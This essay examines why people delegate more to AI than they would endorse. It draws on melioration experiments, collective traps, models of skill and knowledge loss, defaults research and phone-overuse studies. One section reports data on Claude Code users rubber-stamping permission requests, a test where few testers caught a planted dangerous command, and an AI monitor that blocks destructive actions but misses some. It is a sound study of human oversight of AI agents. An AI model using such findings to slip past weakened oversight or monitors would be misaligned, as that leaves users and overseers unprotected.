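People also did worse when the consequences were spread over more choices. In another experiment with delays, they chose the tempting key about 85% of the time when the last ten choices mattered, compared with 46% when only the last three did. Even ten choices covered less than a minute, whereas the effects of delegation on a manager's knowledge would take months to appear, and nobody shows her a number for them.

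Impatience seems to explain little of this. Herrnstein and colleagues also ran the task with coins that subtracted money, which made always choosing the faster coin the best strategy. If impatience had caused the mistake, people should have done much better in this version. They did only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Whether experience helps depends on the task. Participants in one experiment earned more as the session went on, but those facing delays moved further towards the tempting key during their first session. In the first experiment, showing half of the participants their recent share of choices through the position of an arrow had no clear effect overall. Explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly corrected the tendency. A report showing that the manager delegated 70% of her decisions last month may therefore not be enough.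 She would also need to know how this affects the quality of her decisions.

The sessions lasted about an hour or less, with around $10 at stake, and in most of them participants had to work out the rules for themselves. Herrnstein and colleagues say that melioration is "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice, since many people avoid drugs because they fear addiction. A manager who has seen a colleague lose touch with her department may be just as careful about handing work to AI.

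### Outcomes that nobody voted for

The harm from a small handover can also fall on other people. In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn argued that many separate choices can produce a result that the same people would have rejected if asked about it directly. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he imagines 100 consumers whose individual choices add up to a market decision 100 times as large, which they might not have voted for. A summary by Living Economics uses transport as an example. People choose between cars, planes and trains one journey at a time, but nobody offers them a choice between whole transport systems, including one with much better railways.

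Suppose a firm has 100 managers, and each can let an AI assistant deal with her customers. This saves her 2 units of effort, but she no longer learns things about customers that she would have passed on. The lost knowledge leaves every manager in the firm, including her, 0.05 units worse off. Each manager therefore gains 1.95 units by delegating, whatever the others do. If they all delegate, each saves 2 units and loses 100 × 0.05 = 5, so everyone is 3 units worse off. They would all vote against this outcome, although none has misjudged anything or given in to temptation.

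*Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes a similar trap, with added pressure from competition. In its model, everyone would prefer less AI use overall, but each person keeps using AI heavily to avoid falling behind a standard the others have raised.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model this kind of trap across a whole society. To decide well, people need both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for instance, needs to know about diseases in general and about the particular patient. In the model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When people work to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the shared stock of general knowledge. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug, mainly to fix her own system, helps many others if she posts the solution online.

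An AI that gives advice on individual cases replaces part of the effort people put into learning. They decide better today but add less to the shared stock of knowledge. Each person's contribution is so small that nobody takes it into account.

General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear. The model measures it by its precision, X, which changes from one period to the next as follows:

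1 / next X = 1 / (X + what people learned) + new uncertainty

Suppose general knowledge, X, is 2 and people's learning adds 2, making 4. The remaining uncertainty is the inverse, 1/4, and new uncertainty adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. X is the inverse of that total, so it stays at 2. If AI halves what people learn, the total is 1/3 + 0.25, or about 0.58, and X falls to about 1.7. Learning about one's own case is then less useful, because there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people make even less effort in the next period.

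Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards, which economists call its elasticity. An elasticity of 4, which is a strong response, means that people reduce their effort by about 34% when the reward for it falls by 10%. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge falls to a lower level and stays there. If it is above 4, knowledge that falls below a tipping point declines to nothing, and a sufficiently accurate AI removes the higher level at which knowledge could otherwise settle. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that the result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured.

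The critique also questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI already helps scientists design new proteins. When they extend the model to AI that generates some new knowledge without human effort, they find that the same forces remain as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for people, although knowledge no longer falls to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces each generation with an identical one, with no overlap, so there are no older people to pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the conclusions about stability.

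Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow has declined as people turned to AI for help, with a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This fits the first step of their argument, but it doesn't show that programmers collectively know less, since they may now share their knowledge elsewhere.

People in this model have no present bias and make no mistakes, so better self-control wouldn't help. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a policy that would ban AI of this kind until knowledge recovers and then permanently limit its accuracy. The critique calls this politically infeasible and recommends improving how people pool validated knowledge instead. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off, while more accurate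 AI helps only up to a point.

### A tipping point between skill and reliance

A single person can face a tipping point too. In the melioration example, the advantage of delegating was always 2 units. If the person loses skill by delegating, that advantage can grow, and each handover then makes the next more attractive.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe this with two equations:

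change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θ is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, θₐ is the AI's skill, and p is again the share of tasks delegated. In the first equation, people improve through the tasks they do themselves and lose skill through those they delegate, and Δ sets how fast unused skill fades. In the second, (1 − θ)² measures how far a person's own work falls short of perfect, and (1 − θₐ)² does the same for the AI. Like meliorators, people compare only current results, delegating more when the AI's work is better than theirs and less when it is worse, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

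Almost everyone in this model ends up in one of two stable states, either fully skilled and delegating nothing (θ = 1, p = 0) or with no skill and delegating everything (θ = 0, p = 1). With Huang and Vishnoi's default values (θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2), there is a tipping point at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of 1/3, where the person is exactly as good as the AI and practice just offsets forgetting.

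Suppose two people both start with a skill of 0.5. One delegates 30% of her tasks. The bracket in the first equation is 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.05, so her skill rises. She soon becomes better than the AI, so she delegates less and improves further. The other delegates 40%, which makes the bracket 0.6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.10. His skill falls below the AI's, so he delegates more and loses more skill. A small initial difference in delegation thus leads to opposite outcomes. The share that separates these outcomes depends on a person's skill. It is lower for beginners, so even modest delegation can keep them unskilled.

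A better AI widens the range of starting points from which people end up unskilled. They have to become more skilled before their own work looks better than the AI's, and until then they keep delegating more and practising less. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the tipping point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegated share of about 0.11. The person who delegated 30% and became fully skilled would now end up with no skill. Huang and Vishnoi also show that a better AI can prolong the early period in which delegation improves people's work, so the warning signs come later.

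However, a better AI also makes this outcome less harmful to the quality of the work. Someone who delegates everything falls short of perfect by 0.25 if the AI's skill is 0.5, but only by 0.01 if it is 0.9. Delegation looks bad in the long run partly because, in the model, anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, while the AI doesn't improve. When AI is better than most people will ever be, their remaining reasons to keep the skill are that they value it for itself or need it to check the AI's work.

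The unskilled state is also less extreme if people learn from the AI's work. For example, if they learn from it as fast as they forget, they keep half the AI's level of skill even when they delegate everything.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that adds social pressure to delegate. In its simulations, average human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. By the paper's measure of AI capability, which compares AI and human scores on tests such as medical and bar exams, GPT-4 had already reached about 0.86 in 2023.

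Neither model has been checked against how people decide to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi say theirs is meant to show what can happen, not to fit human behaviour. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget in four fields, including aviation and medicine, but from a single measurement of decline in each. They also fitted their equation for capability to school test scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, but did not fit their equation for delegation. They accept that the evidence doesn't yet support a threshold. A rise in how often people let AI agents act without approval would fit both models, but it would also fit justified trust in agents that have improved.

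### When no single step matters

Even a person who foresees the whole path may not find a step at which she should stop. Warren Quinn (1990) described such a case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and the difference between one setting and the next is too small to feel. Each week he can stay where he is or go up by one, which earns him $10,000, but he can never go back down. At the start of each week he can briefly try any setting, so he knows what lies ahead. Every week it seems reasonable to go up, since he gets the money and feels no difference. Yet at the highest settings he is in agony, and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

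Unlike a meliorator, this man ignores nothing. He prefers each setting to the one before it, and he also prefers the first to the last. Because his preferences run in a circle, he can't use them to decide where to stop.

One objection is that the steps can't all be harmless. The whole series earns him $10 million. If the pain at setting 1,000 outweighs that, and if pain can be added up and measured in money, then the steps must do more than $10,000 worth of harm each on average. On this view, he is making much the same mistake as the meliorating manager, whose losses are also too small to notice one at a time. Those who find the puzzle convincing would reply that a difference he can't feel doesn't hurt him, so there is no harm to add up.

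Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, locate the problem in the self-torturer's goals. Many goals are vague, with no sharp line between doing enough and doing too little. Someone writing a book can take this afternoon off without endangering it, and the same is true of almost any other afternoon, but if she takes them all off, she won't finish it. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that each choice can be permissible while the whole series is irrational, because the series defeats a goal she still has.

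The manager's goal of knowing her department well is vague in the same way, because no single email determines whether she knows her customers. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, researchers who examine her handovers one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. They would have to ask whether she endorses the overall pattern.

### Choosing a stopping point

One reply is that the manager can choose a limit in advance and keep to it. Quinn proposed this for the self-torturer, who should pick a reasonable setting before he starts and stop when he reaches it.

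The limit doesn't have to be exact. In the melioration example, the best share to delegate is 20%, which brings an average of 6.2 units, but any share between 10% and 30% brings at least 6.15. A limit also removes the tipping point from Huang and Vishnoi's model. If people keep the delegated share fixed, their skill settles at a single level wherever it starts. With the default values, someone who always delegates 20% ends up with a skill of about 0.67.

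A badly chosen limit can still do harm. Someone who always delegates 40% ends up with a skill of about 0.43, and the combined work falls short of perfect by about 0.30. That is worse than the 0.25 shortfall from delegating everything, because this person still does most of the work but is no longer very good at it. In this example, a limit improves the work in the long run only if it is below 1/3.

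It is harder to explain why she should stop once she reaches the limit. If she has only been overlooking the effect on her later decisions, a good estimate of that effect gives her a reason to stop, since going beyond 20% lowers her average. The self-torturer has no such reason, because when he reaches the setting he chose, the next one still looks better to him and only his earlier decision counts against it. Quinn thought it can be rational to stick to such a decision. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that going one step further need not be irrational, but that he can't treat every step that way.

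A limit may also need to change. If the assistant improves so that a delegated decision is worth 10 − 5p², the best share rises from 20% to 40%. A manager who refuses to reconsider her limit would then delegate too little, but if she reconsiders it every week, she could end up delegating as much as she would have without one. She could instead review it once a year, or reserve certain kinds of decisions for herself, such as whom to hire. A broken rule about hiring is easier to notice than a rise from 20% to 21%.

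A manager's own limit on delegating does little when most of the harm comes from other people's handovers. If one of the 100 managers keeps dealing with her own customers while the other 99 delegate, she loses 4.95 units, compared with 3 if she delegates too. The managers would all be better off with a limit, but only if they adopt it together.

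## Defaults and friction in how much people delegate

A default is a preset option that applies unless people choose something else. For example, if a firm gives its managers an AI assistant that asks for approval before each action until someone turns this off, they all start with the same amount of oversight. People can still change a default, but it can move them closer to the level of delegation they endorse or further away from it.

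### Why people keep a default

*The Limits of Defaults* (White 2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of participants donated when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Nearly all the difference between the two defaults therefore came from the default of not donating.

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) follow earlier work by Dinner and colleagues in attributing the influence of defaults to three causes. Keeping the preset option saves effort. People may also take it as a recommendation, at least if they trust whoever chose it. Finally, it becomes the reference point for judging the alternatives, and losses from that point weigh more than gains. A manager whose assistant has always asked for approval may see automatic approval as a loss of control, while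 one whose assistant has never asked may see having to give approval as a loss of time.

Present bias makes saving effort more attractive, but a manager who keeps a default because she assumes the software company knows best is acting on a belief. Even if that belief is wrong, more self-control wouldn't change her choice.

### How large the effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice. The effects varied widely, and in two datasets people moved away from the default.

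Defaults had larger effects when two trained raters judged that the defaults implied a recommendation or looked like the status quo. The effects did not clearly vary with the raters' scores for how much effort a default saved, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Outside experiments, the difficulty of opting out varies a lot. In Chile, people could at first refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarised statement.

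Average effects can be too high if researchers mostly publish successful studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this, and one of their checks suggested that studies with larger effects were missing. But they advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

A dispute over how well "nudges" work in general gives more reason for doubt. Nudges are changes in how a choice is presented, such as defaults, reminders and simpler forms. A 2022 analysis by Mertens and colleagues put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 0.04. The correction lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.12 for nudges that change how the options are arranged, which include defaults. The plausible range for this group was 0 to 0.43, so the data don't establish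 an average effect or rule one out.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that such corrections assume the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. An average near zero then implies that about half of all nudges backfire, although 91% of the observed effects were positive. In the same corrected models, the nudges that work as intended have average effects of 0.26 to 0.44. Some nudges may therefore work well, but an average of only the successes would be positive even if half of all nudges backfired.

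The research blog Data Colada calls both the original and the corrected averages meaningless because they combine studies that are too different. The same problem limits what we can learn from DellaVigna and Linos (2020), who found that nudges raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals but only 1.4 points in trials run by government "nudge units". They attribute much of the gap to publication bias. The government trials mostly tested reminders, simpler wording and social comparisons, which probably have weaker effects than defaults.

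Average effects also hide differences between people. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they know they are being nudged. So a default of automatic approval should have the most effect on managers already inclined to delegate.

### Savings defaults over time

Most experiments on defaults record a single choice, but a manager can change her settings on any day. Retirement savings show what happens over a longer period. White cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a savings plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. But people who have to sign up often do so later. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* charts a case in which participation without automatic enrolment rose from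 about 25% after one month to 80% after 20 months.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. When they looked only at the first year of employment, much as early research did, the policies appeared to raise savings by an average of 2.6% of income. The long-run increase was only 0.6% of income.

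Some of this shrinkage has little to do with defaults. Many employees changed jobs before they were entitled to their employer's full contributions, and those who left cashed out 42% of their balances. But employees without automatic enrolment caught up by raising their own contributions, and many others rejected the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

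Present bias may both create and undo the effect of a savings default. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias first keeps people in the plan, because opting out takes effort, and then leads them to spend the money once they change jobs and can withdraw it. Similarly, users may keep a default of manual approval only until turning it off brings immediate relief. This should happen much sooner with an AI assistant than with a pension, because the assistant interrupts its user all day with requests for approval.

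### Paying at every approval or only once

Suppose each approval takes the manager 5 seconds and changing the setting takes 2 minutes. If she counts only her time, she recovers the 2 minutes after 120/5 = 24 approvals, which is within the first day if she gets 50 requests a day. If she never changes the setting, approvals take her about 17 hours over 250 working days.

Present bias hardly delays turning approvals off. With β = 0.7, the 2 minutes needed to change the setting feel like 84 seconds if the manager puts them off until tomorrow, or 36 seconds less than if she acts today. But if she waits, she also has to handle today's requests at 5 seconds each, and eight of them take 40 seconds. Even a naive manager would therefore change the setting on any day when she expects eight or more requests. Turning approvals back on is harder, because it takes 2 minutes and then 5 seconds per request,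 while the benefit comes later, so nothing makes her act today, as with the gym members who were slow to cancel.

Approvals can also prevent mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 would lose her 100 minutes (6,000 seconds), and reading the request always reveals the mistake. Each approval then takes 5 seconds and saves 6 on average, so by her long-run standards she should keep approving.

This is the same trade-off as in her Sunday plan to review proposals. With β = 0.7, an approval is worth −0.8 seconds to her when it is due and +0.7 seconds the day before, so she would like approvals to be off today and on again tomorrow. A day without them gains her only 50 × 0.8 = 40 seconds, so she won't spend 2 minutes changing the setting, but she will if it takes a single 5-second click. A naive manager then plans to turn approvals back on the next morning, when she faces the same choice again. Over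 250 working days she loses about three and a half hours.

In this example, making the setting slower to change protects her from present bias. It does little harm to a manager who is right to stop approving. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, each 5-second approval saves 0.6 seconds on average, so she gains 220 seconds a day by turning approvals off. Changing the setting takes two minutes once, and she recovers that time within the first day.

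However, a slow setting can't stop either manager from clicking "approve" without reading. The time she spends on approvals then buys almost no protection.

### How programmers moved away from approving each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Its default was manual approval until August 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervised it between late 2025 and early 2026.

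| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

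These figures compare people at different stages, so they may not show individuals changing their habits. Only heavy users reach 750 sessions within a few months, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

The most obvious reason to stop using manual approval is the number of interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the agent asked before every file change and command, so nobody could give it a large task and walk away. The user had to stay at the computer, so approving each step took more than 5 seconds of attention at a time. Other reasons are growing trust and the time it takes to discover a setting. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the shift may just reflect people adjusting a cautious default to suit them.

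By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users were avoiding at least some permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

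### Weaker oversight or a better kind

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the same Anthropic article. The figure was 93% in an earlier announcement, which Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes. Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading. But a high approval rate doesn't prove this, since a careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

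An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for programming tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

This fits the view that repeated approvals wear down attention, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful to begin with. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so programmers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify replacing manual approval.

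If people catch so few dangerous commands, it can be right to stop using approvals. In the earlier example, an approval was worth 6 seconds because the manager noticed every harmful action. If she notices only 13.6% of them, it is worth about 0.8 seconds. A harmful action would have to waste more than ten hours of her time, instead of 100 minutes, for 5 seconds per approval to make sense. She might still endorse approvals if she could stay attentive, but that would take more effort than clicking.

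Anthropic interprets its February results more favourably. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, which suggests that they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, seems to delegate according to the stakes. He uses automatic approval for all the code he writes himself, but returns to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

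The rise in interruptions does not necessarily mean that people are paying more attention. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but someone who has turned off approval requests can only interrupt. Interruptions would therefore become more common as people turned off requests, even if they paid less attention overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

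People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic found that, in agents other companies build on its models, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. This could be a sensible response, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but it could equally mean that people give up checking when it becomes tiring. The data record only what users did, not what they had planned to do or would later approve of.

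### Signs that people delegate too little

Anthropic concludes from the same February study that people give AI models less autonomy than the models can handle. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a better model came out, which suggests that existing models could already have worked alone for longer. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while its longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes.

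That comparison is weak evidence of how much people should delegate. METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs, and Anthropic says the two aren't directly comparable. The figure also refers to tasks on which the model succeeds half the time, and few managers would leave an assistant unsupervised on a task it fails that often. The steady growth is better evidence, although Anthropic gains when people use its product more.

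If people do delegate too little, the old default could be part of the cause. New users may have read the constant approval requests as a warning, or never looked for the setting. The default could hold back cautious users who would be better off with automatic approval, while irritating others into turning off checks they would want to keep.

### After the default changed

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans, and it later announced the same change for most Claude apps from late October. People who use this mode delegate the checking as well as the work, because a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

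Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between users or their projects might explain part of the gap. The independent developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

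Users should be less likely to switch away from the new default, auto mode, than from the old one. Anthropic openly recommends it, new users will get used to working without interruptions, and it doesn't drive users away by annoying them dozens of times a day. The effort of switching should matter less than these reasons, because it takes only a keyboard shortcut.

Anthropic could measure the default's effect by randomly assigning new users to start with either manual approval or auto mode. If both groups used auto mode equally often after a few months, the default would have affected only how soon people delegated. This is part of how automatic enrolment affects saving. If Anthropic also asked users at the start how much they wanted to approve later, it could see which default brought them closer to their own plans.

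A default could also have the agent ask for approval less often but at more important moments. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they look at plans more closely, though plans probably also give them more to disagree with. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, eight of every 1,000 actions the manager's assistant took would be irreversible. Reviewing those eight for a minute each would take her 8 minutes, while approving all 1,000 at 5 seconds each would take 83 minutes.

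Auto mode adds friction of this kind for a few actions, such as sending confidential data outside the company. It never approves them, so users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This can work only if the software recognises which actions are serious. Harm from reversible actions can still build up if nobody notices in time to reverse them.

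## Evidence that people use digital technology more than they endorse

Anthropic's records show how often programmers let an agent work unsupervised, but not how often they had planned to. Researchers have asked people about both their actual and planned use of phones and social media, which people often complain of overusing. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people who tried to resist using media, such as television or social media, reported failing 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking and alcohol.

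### Measuring overuse

The simplest method is to ask people how much they would ideally use something and compare the answer with how much they do use it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports such a comparison for about 2,000 American adults. About 42% said they used their smartphone the right amount, and almost nobody said too little. The rest wanted to cut their use by 34% on average, or about 20% across the whole group. But people can state an ideal without having to act on it, and they may name one that sounds respectable. They may also wish for less time on the phone without being willing to give up what they do on it.

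Regret is flawed evidence for a different reason. People judge a past choice after the effort is over and they know how it turned out, as with the manager's second thoughts on Wednesday.

Researchers can also compare people's forecasts of their own use with their actual use, and pay them for accuracy to encourage honest forecasts. This measure misses sophisticated people, who correctly forecast their own overuse. A gap can also appear without a self-control problem, because people may expect to have more free time than they get.

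Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tried to separate two causes of procrastination, present bias and over-optimism about time. In the morning, participants divided a set of tasks between that day and two days later, and in the evening they could change the split. A week later, some of them learned how many tasks they had put off and how badly they had predicted their own bedtimes. This information shouldn't change how much work a present-biased person puts off, but it should help someone who was too optimistic about her time. Among people who had put work off in the first week, those who got the information put off much less in the second. Breig and colleagues classified 39% of the informed procrastinators as too optimistic, 25% as present-biased and 21% as both. These shares are rough because they rest on comparing each person with a similar one who got no information.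 Still, they suggest that a manager who plans to review everything on Monday and doesn't may simply have overestimated how much time she would have.

Finally, researchers can offer people a commitment device, which restricts their own later choices. Someone who accepts one seems to expect that she would otherwise choose badly. But people who don't foresee their own bad choices see no need for limits, others refuse because they value flexibility, and some accept by mistake.

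### An experiment with phone users

Allcott and colleagues combined all of these measures except regret with a record of what people did. Between March and July 2020, an app on participants' Android phones recorded how long they used each app. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day. They randomly assigned two treatments, and some people got both.

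About a quarter of participants received a bonus for using these apps less during one three-week period. The bonus came to $2.50 for each hour they cut, and they learned about it three weeks in advance.

| Period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the bonus | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks with the bonus | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Weeks 1–3 after it ended | −19 minutes |
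| Weeks 4–6 after it ended | −12 minutes |

The lasting reduction suggests that app use is partly habit. Participants predicted this reduction quite well and could have made the bonus easier to earn by cutting down in advance, but they hardly did so.

The second treatment let about 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to these settings took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit in a moment of temptation. Once participants reached a limit, however, they could extend it for that day immediately, extend it after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not extend it at all, depending on their version. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 89% set limits that would have restricted their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, this group used the six apps 22 minutes less per day than people without the feature, a reduction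 of 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

However, they spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps, so their total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes a day. They may have preferred those apps, in which case the limits still helped them.

Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. This underestimate is much smaller than the effect of the limits. Most participants with self-control problems seem to have known roughly how much they would use the apps, so measuring only forecast errors would have missed most of the overuse.

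### How the model reaches 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. In their model, temptation makes people value an hour on the apps more at the moment of use than they did beforehand.

1. The bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, a day. It would therefore take a price of about $2.50/0.93 = $2.68 an hour to reduce daily use by a full hour.
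2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, a day. If they removed all temptation, then temptation had been adding 0.405 × 2.68 = $1.09 to the apparent value of each hour.
3. The way the bonus effect faded implies that each extra minute of daily use, if it continues, eventually creates a desire for about 0.49 minutes more. Those 0.49 minutes strengthen the habit further, and so on, so that the original minute becomes 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes.

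Without temptation, people would in the long run use the apps about 48 minutes less per day (24.3 × 1.96), or 31% of 153 minutes.

The habit step doubles the estimate from 16%, but it fits the data least well of all the steps. If people with limits were gradually losing the habit, the effect of the limits should have grown, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

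Other assumptions probably make the figure too low. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although many participants could extend them. Most of the alternative versions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave larger effects, and so did adjusting the sample to resemble American adults more closely.

The setting may also have affected the results. Participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram early in the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys asked them for their ideal use and then encouraged them to set limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limit feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. Participants therefore chose their limits after being prompted to reflect, so the limits may be close to what they endorse, but could also partly reflect a wish to please the researchers.

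### Overuse of a product that people value

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, emphasises how much people differ. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The average harm in the model is small in money terms, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people were willing to give up for the limits. Across all American social media users, this comes to about $20 billion a year. People can use a platform too much and still be far better off with it than without it, as the brief also cites estimates that a single platform brings its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

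The brief appeared three months after the first trial among thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. That March, jurors in Los Angeles found in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. The verdict concerns the companies' conduct in one case, so it is weak evidence of how much the average user overuses social media.

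It is important to distinguish addictive features from engaging ones, since both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more use in future. The same test would work for a button that lets a manager accept all of an AI's proposals for the day at once. If she would remove the button when planning ahead on Sunday but presses it on Monday, it is addictive in this sense. It is engaging if having it leads her to plan more delegation on Sunday.

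### Using a product because others do

People can also be unhappy with how much they use a product without having a self-control problem. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied products that many people use only because others do, even though they would prefer that the products didn't exist. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Some answers could lead to real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

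The students put a price on three situations. In the first, they would deactivate their own account while everyone else stayed on the platform. In the second, the researchers would also pay the other participating students at their university to deactivate. In the third, all participating students, including themselves, would deactivate together. The table shows the average answers of people who used each platform.

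| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have offers to leave too | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Most earlier studies asked users only about quitting TikTok while others stayed. That question compares using TikTok with being left out, which makes TikTok look valuable. If the average user would gain $24 from everyone on campus quitting but lose $55 by quitting alone, then being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse for her than nobody on campus having it, so she uses it to avoid being left out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason such users gave for staying.

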